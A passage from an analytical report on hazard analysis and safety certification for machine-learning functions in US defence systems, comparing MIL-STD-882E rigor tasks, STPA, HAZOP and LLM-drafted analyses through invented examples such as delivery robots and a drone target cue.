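A learned function that controls something lethal, with nobody able to intervene, has an index of 1, so its developers must analyse the code. JS-SSA lists questions that reviewers must answer, such as whether the programmers coded the intended function correctly, whether they accounted for all normal and abnormal inputs, and whether the code does anything unintended. Another task required only at index 1 is to verify that every variable and functional statement in a safety-critical module has a predefined behaviour.

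Training sets the values of a network's weights, so the weights have no predefined behaviour. Developers could still nominally complete the tasks by reviewing the short program that runs the network and testing every line, but they would learn almost nothing about the network's mistakes.

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards conclude that full rigor would probably be impossible for such a function. They also expect the lack of guidance to prevent certification. The second claim is too strong, because the standard lets a manager seek acceptance of a High risk when tasks are incomplete. However, whoever accepts that risk would not know whether the true risk was high or low, because the rating reflects missing analysis.

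### The Navy's package robots

To find out where existing methods fall short, Nagy and Sivapragasam designed a fictional weapon-like system based on real Navy research projects. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees the safety of Navy weapons, paid for the work.

As in Nagy and Miller's example, two robots travel part of the way by truck to deliver packages, but here both deliver to a single recipient. After leaving the trucks, they walk along GPS waypoints that a learned mission planner has chosen. At a set distance from the recipient, a switching function transfers navigation to a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. This network detects the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared pictures and steers the robot to the recipient, avoiding obstacles and thieves. The developers have some real pictures of recipients' profiles but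 train the network largely on synthetic ones, set against synthetic streets, buildings and weather.

The packages are hazardous, and delivering one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The recipient will leave after taking the first package, so a robot that arrives late may give the second one to somebody else. Another learned function adjusts the robots' speed and direction to make them arrive together.

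The study's analysts found that functional hazard analysis could establish which of these functions were safety-significant without being changed. They also wanted a way to identify functions that need extra questions without arguing about what counts as artificial intelligence. Their "AI Type" score gives a function one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, rather than an equation that accurately describes the physics, and another point if the data are only a sample of the cases that could occur. Any function with at least one point is an AI Type.

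The recognition network scores two, because its training images are largely synthetic and cover only some of the views it could encounter. A straight line fitted to a sample of test firings would also score at least one, although an engineer could check it in an afternoon. A score of two triggers no more work than a score of one. The test is useful for flagging a wide range of functions, but it doesn't show how hard each one will be to analyse.

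The first three of the six recommendations below each add a column to the functional hazard analysis. The other three concern the subsystem hazard analysis, which studies each part of the system in more detail.

1. Score each safety-significant function that may use machine learning and name the algorithm. If it is a deep network (here, one with three or more layers), record whether there are enough training data and, if not, whether the developers considered an older and simpler method.
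2. Verify that the function needs machine learning at all. Developers should explain whether they could write it conventionally, perhaps by dividing the cases into smaller groups and coding a rule for each.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. The record should show whether a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the output. If not, the developers must document the method's weaknesses, its expected success rate, the source and sufficiency of the data, and whether outsiders will review the data and validate the success rate.
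4. Describe the subsystem's hazards in the same kind of table as for any other function.
5. Add a "Focus" column to the table of rigor tasks to group them by subject, and use it to examine corrupted inputs.
6. Add questions about how the developers gather, organise and manage the training data.

The fifth recommendation comes with six questions about every message, database query or other interface that feeds the algorithm. If rain knocks out the robot's infrared channel, the analyst first asks whether this would change the data enough to require more training. If so, the analyst asks whether the training set needs a different composition or new sources, whether the developers will include the fault when they compare algorithms, and how many more examples they need. The last two questions are whether they can obtain enough examples and whether those will represent the real fault adequately.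 Clean synthetic pictures with infrared switched off would not, because they lack the raindrops on the colour lens.

For the sixth, the study divides training data into three kinds: data from several separate sources, data from a single source that supplies many attributes together, and a mixture of the two. In each case, the training inputs have to match what the function will receive in service. For instance, a network trained on perfectly aligned colour and infrared images may do badly if the robot's two sensors are slightly misaligned.

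Nagy and Sivapragasam demonstrate the subsystem questions on part of the mission planner, a Naïve Bayes classifier that uses 17 attributes to choose among five planning models. They picked a simple algorithm to keep attention on the questions. But an analyst can read the probabilities inside such a classifier, so the example doesn't test the questions on the harder case of the recognition network. The system was also still being built when they published. Their work shows that analysts can fill in the tables, but not that the tables reveal hazards an experienced team would otherwise miss.

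### Rating the recognition function

To rate the function "recognise the recipient and guide the robot to that person", an analyst would start with four kinds of failure. If the robot never recognises the recipient, it keeps walking around with a hazardous package, and the severity depends on the contents. If the network matches the wrong person, the robot hands over the package and the mishap is Catastrophic. If the robot offers the package before the match is complete, any passer-by might take it, which is also Catastrophic. If one robot's match comes late, the recipient may already have left with the first package, and the second package may go to a stranger. The function is safety-critical because its worst severity is Catastrophic.

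The next step is to assign the function a control category. It belongs in category 1 because the scenario includes no check between the network's match and the handover. Combined with a Catastrophic severity, this gives an index of 1, so the developers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

Suppose the designers add an operator who watches the video and can order the robot to stop. If the operator has enough time to react, the function moves to category 2, but its index is still 1. The function would have to be in category 3 to get an index of 2, which does not require code analysis. Category 4 would give an index of 3, but software that steers the robot to a person cannot qualify for it.

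The other way to lower the index is to reduce the severity. JS-SSA uses the severity before mitigation, so on a strict reading, putting a padlock on the package would not lower the index, but making its contents harmless would.

### When less control is real and when it exists only on paper

The study's main advice is to give the learned function less control, with category 3 as the goal for any function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap. This advice is sensible, though limited, because it removes a task that nobody can perform usefully and shifts the burden to parts of the system that engineers can analyse.

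Changing a function's category doesn't make the network easier to understand. Index 2 still calls for analysis of the requirements and the design, and the study lists as an open question what design analysis means when even the developer has a limited grasp of how the network works. Condition/decision coverage is as uninformative for a network as the stricter measure. Programmes may also be tempted to reclassify a function, because moving it from category 1 to category 3 lowers the recorded risk from High to Serious even if they do none of the required work. The change of category has to reflect a real change in the system.

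JS-SSA offers a good way to find out how much protection the rest of the system provides when the software fails. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to the mishap, and assign software failure a probability of one. The figures below are invented and are for a case in which the network has led the robot to the wrong person.

In the first design, the operator's screen shows "match: 97 per cent" and an approval button. The operator has no grounds for disagreeing and approves every time, so the probability that a wrong match leads to a wrong delivery is one.

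In the second, the robot holds on to the package while the operator compares live video with a photograph of the recipient. In trials with stand-ins, operators reject 95 of 100 wrong people, so the probability of accepting a wrong person is now 0.05.

A third design adds a lock that opens only when a radio tag carried by the recipient responds. If the lock opens wrongly once in 1,000 attempts and its failures are independent of the operator's, the probability is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000.

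If the network actually picks the wrong person in 2 per cent of deliveries, the three designs deliver to the wrong person in 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million cases. A programme could describe all three as having "a human in the loop". The first belongs in category 1. The second is safer than the first, but it has only one protection, and the Department of Defense definition of category 3 requires redundant, independent ones. It is safer to leave it in category 2, with an index of 1. Only for the third is there a good case for category 3, and so far only for the hazard of a wrong match.

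The late robot is a separate hazard, and the operator's check could make it worse. Suppose each comparison takes eight seconds and one operator handles both robots in turn. The first robot delivers after eight seconds and the second after 16, by which time the recipient may have gone. The designers could prevent this by making both robots wait until the operator has approved both matches. But if the recipient won't wait 16 seconds, the designers need a second operator or a different plan. Category 3 requires protections that can respond in time to every hazardous condition the analysts have defined.

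Complacency could also weaken the operator's check. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a briefing to a defence engineering conference, lists failure modes that include operators trusting the system too much, losing trust in it or ignoring it. The figure in the fault tree should therefore come from operators who have used the system for a while. If the only safeguard is an instruction to look before approving, and nothing physically holds the package back, the protection is a procedure. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone for Catastrophic hazards.

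Conventional software can handle some of the safety work. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could stop the robot releasing its package more than five metres from the agreed meeting point or outside the agreed two-minute window. Reviewers can read those lines and test every branch. The check is then safety-critical and needs its own rating, but the existing tasks suit this kind of software.

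Some functions must keep control, for instance because a missile would arrive before a person could respond. For these functions, the third recommendation is for the developers to document the function's limits. This gives the person who signs better information, but the function stays in category 1, and the manager must still deal with a High risk if the code analysis is missing.

### The Army's plan to adapt each step

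The Army faced a similar problem in certifying that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before soldiers receive it. Schumeg (2022), in *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, reported that the level of rigor had to be adapted to the way developers build AI, and planned new definitions of autonomy level, criticality index and rigor tasks.

In a 2024 briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel announced that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun to update its software safety policy, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, for every step of software safety that AI affects. The briefing lists the steps but gives no new criteria for them. The questions in the table use the package robots to illustrate what the new criteria would have to settle.

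| Step in the Army process | A question for the package robots |
|---|---|
| Describe the operational concept | In which streets, crowds and weather may the robots deliver? |
| Set criteria for severity | How should analysts rate a handover to a bystander rather than a soldier? |
| Set criteria for control authority | Does an operator with eight seconds to decide count as a check? |
| Determine the level of rigor | Which tasks should replace a review of the network's code? |
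| Assess risk through hazard analyses and integrity tasks | Which hazards begin in the synthetic images? |
| Assess problem reports, anomalies and defects | Is one wrong match in 1,000 a defect or the expected error rate? |
| Determine the software's contribution to system risk | How much risk does an untested lighting condition add? |
| Set criteria for design and software changes | Does retraining on 500 new images make a new version that needs approval? |

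The question about problem reports shows why small edits to the old rules may not be enough. In conventional software, a wrong output usually means there is a fault to find and correct. A learned function will make some errors even when its developers have done everything they planned, so the Army would need a rule for when those errors require action.

Mutuel also identifies seven points in an AI system's life where safety concerns arise. They range from hazards in the stored data to monitoring in service, and include the independence of training and testing and the pruning of a model (removing parts of it). The commands that receive a system would be responsible for monitoring it, which would link the risk in the equipment to the risk in how units use it.

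The briefing sorts AI into three levels: assistance to a person (1), teaming (2) and advanced automation (3). The office expected to handle systems up to level 3A, in which the AI makes decisions that a person can override. An override alone can move a function only as far as control category 2. If the possible mishap is Catastrophic, the index is therefore 1, and these Army systems face the same code-analysis requirement as the Navy's robots.

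### Where the revision stands in 2026

In January 2021, the Air Force's materiel command tried to add AI to the standard itself by drafting a successor, MIL-STD-882F. Green reports that the draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. But its AI criticality matrix and AI criticality index, the counterparts of the two tables used to decide how much work a function needs, were unfinished.

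The Pentagon then reconsidered whether to keep the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the department decided in February 2021 to set up a joint working group and approved its charter that September. The group could recommend a revision, a switch to a non-government standard, or a mix of the two. Change 1, published in September 2023, met commitments on reducing harm to civilians but was not the AI revision.

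By October 2024 the working group had prioritized its list of 62 gaps and scheduled six meetings to review them. It was also preparing to ask outside standards bodies whether they could meet the department's needs. If the department chose to keep its own standard, the Air Force would publish the changes first as 882F and then as 882G.

The old edition, MIL-STD-882E, was still in use in mid-2026. In June, a standards catalogue listed the Air Force's Change 1 as active and most current. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local Department of the Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to MIL-STD-882E for High risks. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), says the working group is updating the standard.

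The same office lists the joint software safety authorities as reviewing the software guidance. That guidance includes the 2018 task guide and the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), which is older than MIL-STD-882E.

A programme that wants rigor tasks suited to a learned function therefore has to tailor the existing ones. JS-SSA allows this if the developer and the government buyer both approve and the reasons are recorded. The standard also permits different matrices if the military department concerned formally approves them. A programme could draw on the fourteen tasks that Nagy wrote for AI functions in 2022. Two programmes with similar networks could still agree on different tasks, and a reviewer comparing them would have no official AI index for judging which had done enough.

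## What do analyses of control and interaction add?

Functional hazard analysis starts from a function going wrong, so it can miss accidents in which everything works as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe one in which no part failed. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot, following the plan for a test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

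The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such cases. Analysts who use it treat safety as a control problem, in which people and machines issue commands and harm can follow when a command does not suit the situation. Analysts who use HAZOP, an older method, examine what passes between the parts of a system and how each flow could depart from the design.

### STPA applied to a target cue

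In an invented example, a helicopter crew launches a small drone to search for missile launchers ahead. A learned detector on the drone picks out launchers in its pictures. For each one, the drone sends a cue (a picture, a label and a position) to an operator at a command post, who can order a rocket battery to fire at that position.

The drone photographs a launcher at a village crossroads. A hill then blocks the radio for 50 seconds, within the 60 the specification allows. The display shows the cue one second after it arrives. The operator correctly confirms that the picture shows a launcher and orders fire, which takes 20 seconds. The rockets land exactly on the photographed position 60 seconds later. By then the picture is 131 seconds old, the launcher has driven away and a bus has stopped at the crossroads. The detector identified the launcher correctly, the equipment met its requirements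 and the operator followed the procedure.

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, so it can include a failed mission or a leaked secret as well as a mishap. In this example, the losses are the death of civilians or friendly troops (L1) and the destruction of the helicopter (L2). A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to mention individual components when they describe hazards, and to keep the list to about seven to ten. Two are enough for this example: the system directs fire at a place the target has left (H1), and the helicopter comes within range of an active launcher (H2). Analysts reverse a hazard to get a constraint, so H1 becomes "the system must direct fire only at a place where the target still is".

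The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The commander gives the operator rules for opening fire. The operator tells the drone where to look and the battery where to shoot, and the drone returns cues. Each controller acts on a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls, which for the operator includes the launcher's position. The diagram already shows a gap, because the operator can order fire but receives nothing that indicates where the launcher is now.

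Analysts then look for circumstances that would make each command unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for the order to fire.

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator does not order fire while a launcher threatens the helicopter | H2 |
| Given when unsafe | The operator orders fire at a crossroads that the launcher has left | H1 |
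| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator orders fire only after the helicopter is within range | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator lets the battery keep firing after the launcher has left | H1 |

Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete, but this does not extend to the circumstances. Analysts still have to think of cases such as a launcher that drives away. The four kinds resemble the four kinds of failure in functional hazard analysis, but an entry in this table describes the true state of the world, so a careful order based on a correct cue can still count as unsafe. Analysts also do not take safeguards into account at this stage, so a "cancel" button would not remove any of the rows.

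The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the harm could occur. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. In the example, the operator believes the position is current because the screen shows when each cue arrived but not when the drone took the picture. In other scenarios, the command is safe but something goes wrong in carrying it out. For example, the launcher might be at the crossroads when the operator orders fire, but leave while the radio delays the order. An enemy could cause the same delay by jamming, so security specialists can work from the same diagram. Analysts can derive a requirement from each scenario, such as displaying the age of the picture, and a test, such as moving the launcher while the radio is blocked.

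The detector is a single box in this diagram. Analysts can work out when a wrong cue would be dangerous without knowing how the network's weights produce it. But they will struggle to write a scenario that explains why the detector labels a bus as a launcher, since the reason probably lies in the training data. STPA therefore helps more with the system around a network than with the network itself.

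### The Army's use of STPA

Mutuel reports that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has drawn a control structure for drones of this sort, which the Army calls launched effects. The office's analysts first identify the stakeholders from operational concepts, military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. Their example list includes commanders, aircrew, maintainers, ground troops, pilot instructors and noncombatants, but not enemies. As noncombatants, the passengers on the bus would count as stakeholders from the first step, even though they have no part in operating or buying the system.

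Mutuel compares the four steps with the eight in MIL-STD-882E and links them at three points. The losses and hazards, stated in their operational context, help with hazard identification. The unsafe control actions add the circumstances in which each hazard arises. The loss scenarios supply causes, which lead to the requirements and test cases a programme needs to reduce a risk and verify the reduction.

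None of STPA's four steps produces a probability. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method and object to failure probabilities for human decisions as well as for software. A programme that uses STPA must still get a likelihood from another source before it can assign a risk level. It also still needs functional hazard analysis to set the level of rigor, because STPA does not rate how much control the software has. The two methods are therefore better used together than as alternatives.

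The office tried its approach on future vertical lift, the Army's family of new aircraft and the systems that work with them. The analysts found missing interfaces and produced test cases that spanned several disciplines. In the cue example, a missing interface would be the link for telling the operator that the launcher has moved. Mutuel gives no counts and does not describe the interfaces, so an outsider cannot judge how serious the gaps were or whether another method would have revealed them. Service experience may not answer these questions, because the Army cancelled FARA, the scout helicopter in the office's example, in February 2024.

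The office reports that one benefit is bringing specialists together. Safety, software, cybersecurity and human-factors staff usually work on separate analyses, and a decision in one field can create a hazard in another. For instance, a security rule requiring the drone's radio to log in again after every interruption would make the cues older when they arrive. With a shared control structure, whoever wrote the rule could see who is waiting for the cues.

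Mutuel nonetheless concludes that such analyses "carve an avenue but not a complete solution". Technology and plans for its use are changing faster than the Army can update its regulations, and existing hazard analyses may not suit some AI systems because their uses are too flexible or uncertain.

### A document-retrieving model for intelligence analysts

The Pentagon's developmental test office also has to evaluate software that only answers questions, in which commands are harder to identify than in systems that launch drones and fire rockets. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), a study by the research organisation MITRE for that office, applies STPA to a language model that works with a document search. An intelligence analyst types a question, the software finds relevant passages in a collection, and the model writes an answer from them. The case is fictional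 and uses business intelligence as a stand-in, with staff who track competitors and brief their leaders.

Charnetzki and Pomales found that listing hazards from scratch was slow and difficult even for experts, and that long lists soon overwhelmed the people setting priorities. So they built a reusable model of how harm develops, in which a user asks something, the system answers, the user acts on the answer, and harm may follow. They drew six scenarios from this model. AI specialists judge how prevalent each hazard is likely to be, and users judge how it would affect the mission.

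| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices an answer of unacceptable quality | High | High |
| A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content | High | Moderate |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| The user cannot correct an answer of unacceptable quality | Low | High |
| The user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
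| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

Each scenario comes with questions for the programme. For the top scenario, these include whether the documents contradict each other, whether an answer requires inference, and how users will judge the answer's quality. For example, two reports might disagree about whether a bridge can carry tanks, and the model's answer might cite only the favourable one. The analyst would see a fluent answer with a genuine source and have little reason to look for the other report.

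The ratings are judgements about a fictional system, so another programme should not copy them. The model of harm is also simpler than a full control structure, because it follows one user and one answer. On a real intelligence staff, a supervisor might approve the summary and a commander might act on it without learning that a language model wrote it. To find that gap, an analyst would need to diagram those people and the information they receive. The six scenarios are a good way to start a discussion with a programme office, but somebody still has to examine the decisions that follow from an answer.

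### HAZOP and its extension to machine learning

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry, which has used it for about 50 years. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of experts divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and picks out attributes such as flow or pressure. The team then combines each attribute with guide words. For example, "no" with "flow" suggests an empty pipe, and the team looks for causes, consequences and remedies. Applying the guide words to the cues from the drone might produce the following deviations.

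| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No cues arrive | The helicopter flies towards a launcher that nobody has reported |
| More | Hundreds of cues arrive together | The operator overlooks the urgent one |
| Less | The picture arrives with little detail | The operator mistakes a lorry for a launcher |
| Late | The cue arrives after the launcher has left | The rockets hit whatever is there now |
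| Other than | The cue carries another vehicle's position | The rockets hit that vehicle |

A HAZOP team using the guide word "late" would find the accident with the bus, provided it assumes that a cue is meant to show where the launcher is now. But HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from departures from the design intent. If the team instead measured lateness against the radio's 60-second limit, a cue that took 50 seconds would not be late, and the team might move on. This mistake is less likely with STPA because its analysts compare the command with the actual situation.

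Qi and colleagues extended HAZOP to learned components in a method called HILLS, with funding from the British defence laboratory Dstl among others. They divide the system into three levels and analyse each separately. The system level covers hardware, users and data links. The lifecycle level covers building the model, including collecting and labelling data. The inner level covers the network's layers, one by one or, for large networks, in blocks. They call problems at the lower two levels latent hazards because these can cause a mishap only through the rest of the system.

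Some old guide words needed new meanings in HILLS. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, here means too little data. The researchers also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that people cannot label).

Their case study is an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock, using a neural network to locate the dock in camera images. At the system level, the vehicle takes no action during a brief loss of camera data, and the current pushes it off course. The team's suggested remedies include adding a second, acoustic guidance system and keeping the greatest safe distance when uncertain. At the lifecycle level, a person mislabels an image and the network becomes less accurate, so the team proposes checking the labels. At the inner level, the network extracts features imprecisely because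 it has too few layers, so the team proposes adding more.

The lifecycle level is the most useful addition, since it gives a safety team a systematic reason to examine labelling and data collection. The inner level is less convincing, because adding layers is general advice for building networks and doesn't help identify which docks the vehicle will fail to recognise. Qi and colleagues allow a team that has already dealt with every hazard at the other levels to stop before this one.

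Connecting the levels is also difficult. The researchers suggest matching guide words across levels, so that "no localisation" at one level may be related to "no action" at another. But they acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause. As an alternative, they propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by conditional probabilities. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and they regard using such a network in practice as an open challenge. The published case covers the vehicle's perception but not its learned motion planning, where further hazards could arise.

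*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) provides a different set of prompts for the point where a person reads a machine's output. Analysts consider, for example, whether errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input greatly alters the output, and how performance declines near the edge of the operating envelope. In a fictional airport, software recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, it is useless. If this happens often enough, the controller may start to ignore the software, or to accept its advice without understanding it. An analyst should record both reactions, because a remedy for one could encourage the other.

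### How the methods compare and what they cost

In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compare functional hazard analysis with STPA for systems made of several interacting, software-intensive parts, and conclude that STPA is the better choice. They were interested in finding new safety requirements, however, not in setting the level of rigor.

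The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a trial of STPA on real systems, reported in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Specialists from the American, European and Brazilian civil aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to systems that had already been through the standard safety process. The organisers then compared the results with problems found in service that neither the STPA teams nor the original teams had known about. The specialists had found real flaws in design, requirements, human interaction and operations that the original teams had overlooked.

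Because the service record was withheld, this is stronger evidence than a demonstration on an invented system. But some of the gain may have come from fresh experts reviewing the system again, which could help with any method. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice, but hindsight can bias opinions about a famous accident.

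*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* reports a similar result for an aircraft wheel brake, the worked example in ARP 4761, a civil aviation standard whose process includes functional hazard assessment. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson and Thomas go further and state that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent figures would be a safer basis for a programme's budget.

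Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, are less optimistic about cost, which they consider the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. One of the few published figures comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, which Mylius (2025) describes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That looks like good value, but analysing a weapon system with several crews and a classified network could take far longer. A programme also pays for the analysis before it saves money by avoiding redesign. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain, which matters to a programme with few trained analysts.

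The result also depends on who takes part. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Mutuel reports that the project team was "foundational to success" and that it needed a facilitator, several disciplines and people willing to question their own assumptions. In the cue example, a radio engineer would know about the 50-second gap and a soldier would know how quickly a launcher can leave. If either is absent, the team may complete every table and still miss the hazard.

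### Language models as aids to the analysis

The tables are long and repetitive, so engineers have begun to draft them with language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects earlier results. Charalampidou and colleagues found in 2024 that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. S. Qi and colleagues (not the team behind HILLS) tried four leading models on HAZOP in 2025 and found that between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Newer models are considerably more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a programme would get today.

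Siddique worries more about the effect of a draft on the engineer who reviews it. The draft suggests what kinds of hazard to look for, and checking its entries takes time away from finding others. An engineer may also doubt a hazard that the model did not mention, while managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. The proposed model of this effect is

Q = a + (1 − a) × r × h,

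where a is the share of hazards the AI finds, h is the share an unaided engineer would find, r is the fraction of that ability the engineer keeps while reviewing the draft, and Q is the share they find together. With a = 0.65, h = 0.85 and r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, the result is 68 per cent. The engineer would have done better alone. To match the engineer's 85 per cent, the AI would have to find about 84 per cent of the hazards by itself. (The paper prints 74 per cent, which does not follow from its own formula.)

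If the engineer finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI to find gaps, the estimate rises to 90 per cent. If three engineers and the AI work separately and combine their lists, the estimate is 88 per cent. Almost all of that gain comes from the additional engineers, because removing the AI from the same formula lowers the result by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Siddique chose all these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The formula therefore cannot show that AI drafts make analyses worse. It does suggest an easy precaution, which is for a programme to have its engineers write their own list of hazards before they open the draft.

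Tetteh and colleagues tried to make the drafts themselves more dependable. In their STPA tool, ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The tool also checks for vague requirements, unverified standards and missing links, and blocks distribution of a faulty report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it. In a separate test with 20 prompts designed to provoke bad analysis, giving the model 21 written principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

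The choice of model still had a large effect. Tetteh and colleagues used models from five vendors to analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since surpassed both. A longer list may contain more real hazards or just more entries to reject. If an expert needed half an hour for each entry, reviewing 183 would take more than 91 hours, which could cancel much of the time saved in drafting.

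The blank entries also don't guarantee a complete analysis, because the language model itself lists the controllers and commands. If it left the rocket battery out of the cue example, the tool would create no entries for the battery, yet all the existing entries could be complete. Engineers who know the system should therefore check the control structure before the model continues. Siddique points out that a reviewer cannot tell from a finished table whether engineers thought independently or merely edited a draft, so the programme needs to record whether the engineers' own analysis or the model's draft came first.

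## How are mitigations chosen and described?

MIL-STD-882E ranks mitigations in decreasing order of effectiveness. The Navy's package robots, for example, might hand a hazardous package to the wrong person. To reduce the risk, their designers could make the contents harmless, fit a lock, add an alarm or tell the operator to be careful. Harmless contents protect the recipient whatever anyone does, whereas an instruction works only if somebody follows it at the right moment.

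### The order of precedence

The Department of Defense standard lists five kinds of measure. A team should move down the list only when the measures higher up are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as a lock that interrupts the events leading to the mishap.
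4. Provide devices that warn people of a hazardous condition.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Teams should avoid relying on these alone for Critical hazards as well as Catastrophic ones.

The list names no machine-learning measures, so the placements in this table are an interpretation.

| Mitigation | Likely place in the order |
|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm instead of a learned one | Design change |
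| Narrower operating envelope | Engineered feature if the machine enforces it, procedure if only the manual does |
| Second channel that must agree with the first | Engineered feature |
| Simple verified limiter | Engineered feature |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Engineered feature if it triggers a safe response, warning device if it alerts an operator |
| Human approval | Procedure, even when a lock waits for the approval |

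A programme can often move a measure up the order by building it into the machine. For example, it can replace a procedure such as "Do not use in rain" with an engineered feature, such as a rain sensor that keeps the robot in its truck. Either measure restricts when the robots can operate, so a soldier may have to carry the package on wet days.

Replacing the network with conventional code removes the network's errors but not the hazard, because the new code could also pick the wrong person. Nagy and Sivapragasam nonetheless write that learned algorithms "need to be avoided in critical functions". That is good advice for a function such as route timing, which engineers may be able to write as equations. It is less helpful for recognising people, because conventional code might well make more mistakes than the network.

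A limiter works when the danger depends on something simple to measure. One example is the rule that keeps a robot from releasing its package away from the meeting point. No short rule can determine whether the person there is the recipient, so the designers need another kind of check for that.

The standard also warns that a measure designed for one discipline may create hazards in another. For example, a robot's lock that stays shut whenever there is doubt protects strangers from being handed a hazardous package by mistake, but it may leave the robot standing in a busy street with the package.

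### When two safeguards share a weakness

Suppose again that the robots' recognition network picks the wrong person in 2 per cent of deliveries. The designers add a second network to check each match, and in the laboratory this checker misses 10 per cent of wrong matches. If the two networks fail independently, the share of deliveries that go to the wrong person is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

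But the laboratory tested the checker on strangers chosen at random, and the recogniser's mistakes are not random. They mostly involve people who look like the recipient. If the developers trained both networks on the same synthetic pictures, the checker may find the same people difficult. The calculation therefore needs the checker's miss rate on the recogniser's actual errors:

P(wrong delivery) = P(recogniser wrong) × P(checker misses, given that the recogniser is wrong).

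If the checker misses 60 per cent of the recogniser's wrong matches, the combined error rate is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent. In 10,000 deliveries, the recogniser would make 200 wrong matches and the checker would miss 120 of them, instead of the 20 the designers expected.

The risk matrix does not always show this difference. On the example scale, measured per delivery, 0.2 per cent is Occasional and 1.2 per cent is Probable, but the risk level is High in both cases because a wrong delivery is Catastrophic. If the severity were only Critical, correcting the rate from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent would raise the level from Serious to High.

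Testers have to measure the checker's miss rate on cases that the recogniser got wrong. Those cases take time to collect, but without them testers can only guess that the two fail independently. Designers can also make shared failures less likely by having the checker use different evidence, such as a radio tag that the recipient carries. Even then, an enemy could defeat both checks by sending a lookalike with a stolen tag.

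The checker will also stop some correct deliveries. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct matches, it will make 490 needless stops and 80 that prevent a wrong delivery. About six in seven stops would be needless, and an operator who has to clear them may soon start overriding the checker.

### What a mitigation record should contain

Showing that a measure is in place does not show that it works. For example, an inspector could confirm that the checker runs on every robot without learning how many lookalikes it stops.

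The standard's minimum fields for the hazard log omit the conditions a mitigation assumes, the ways it can fail, and the result that would show it is ineffective. The log for a learned function needs these entries too, as in this invented record for the checker.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
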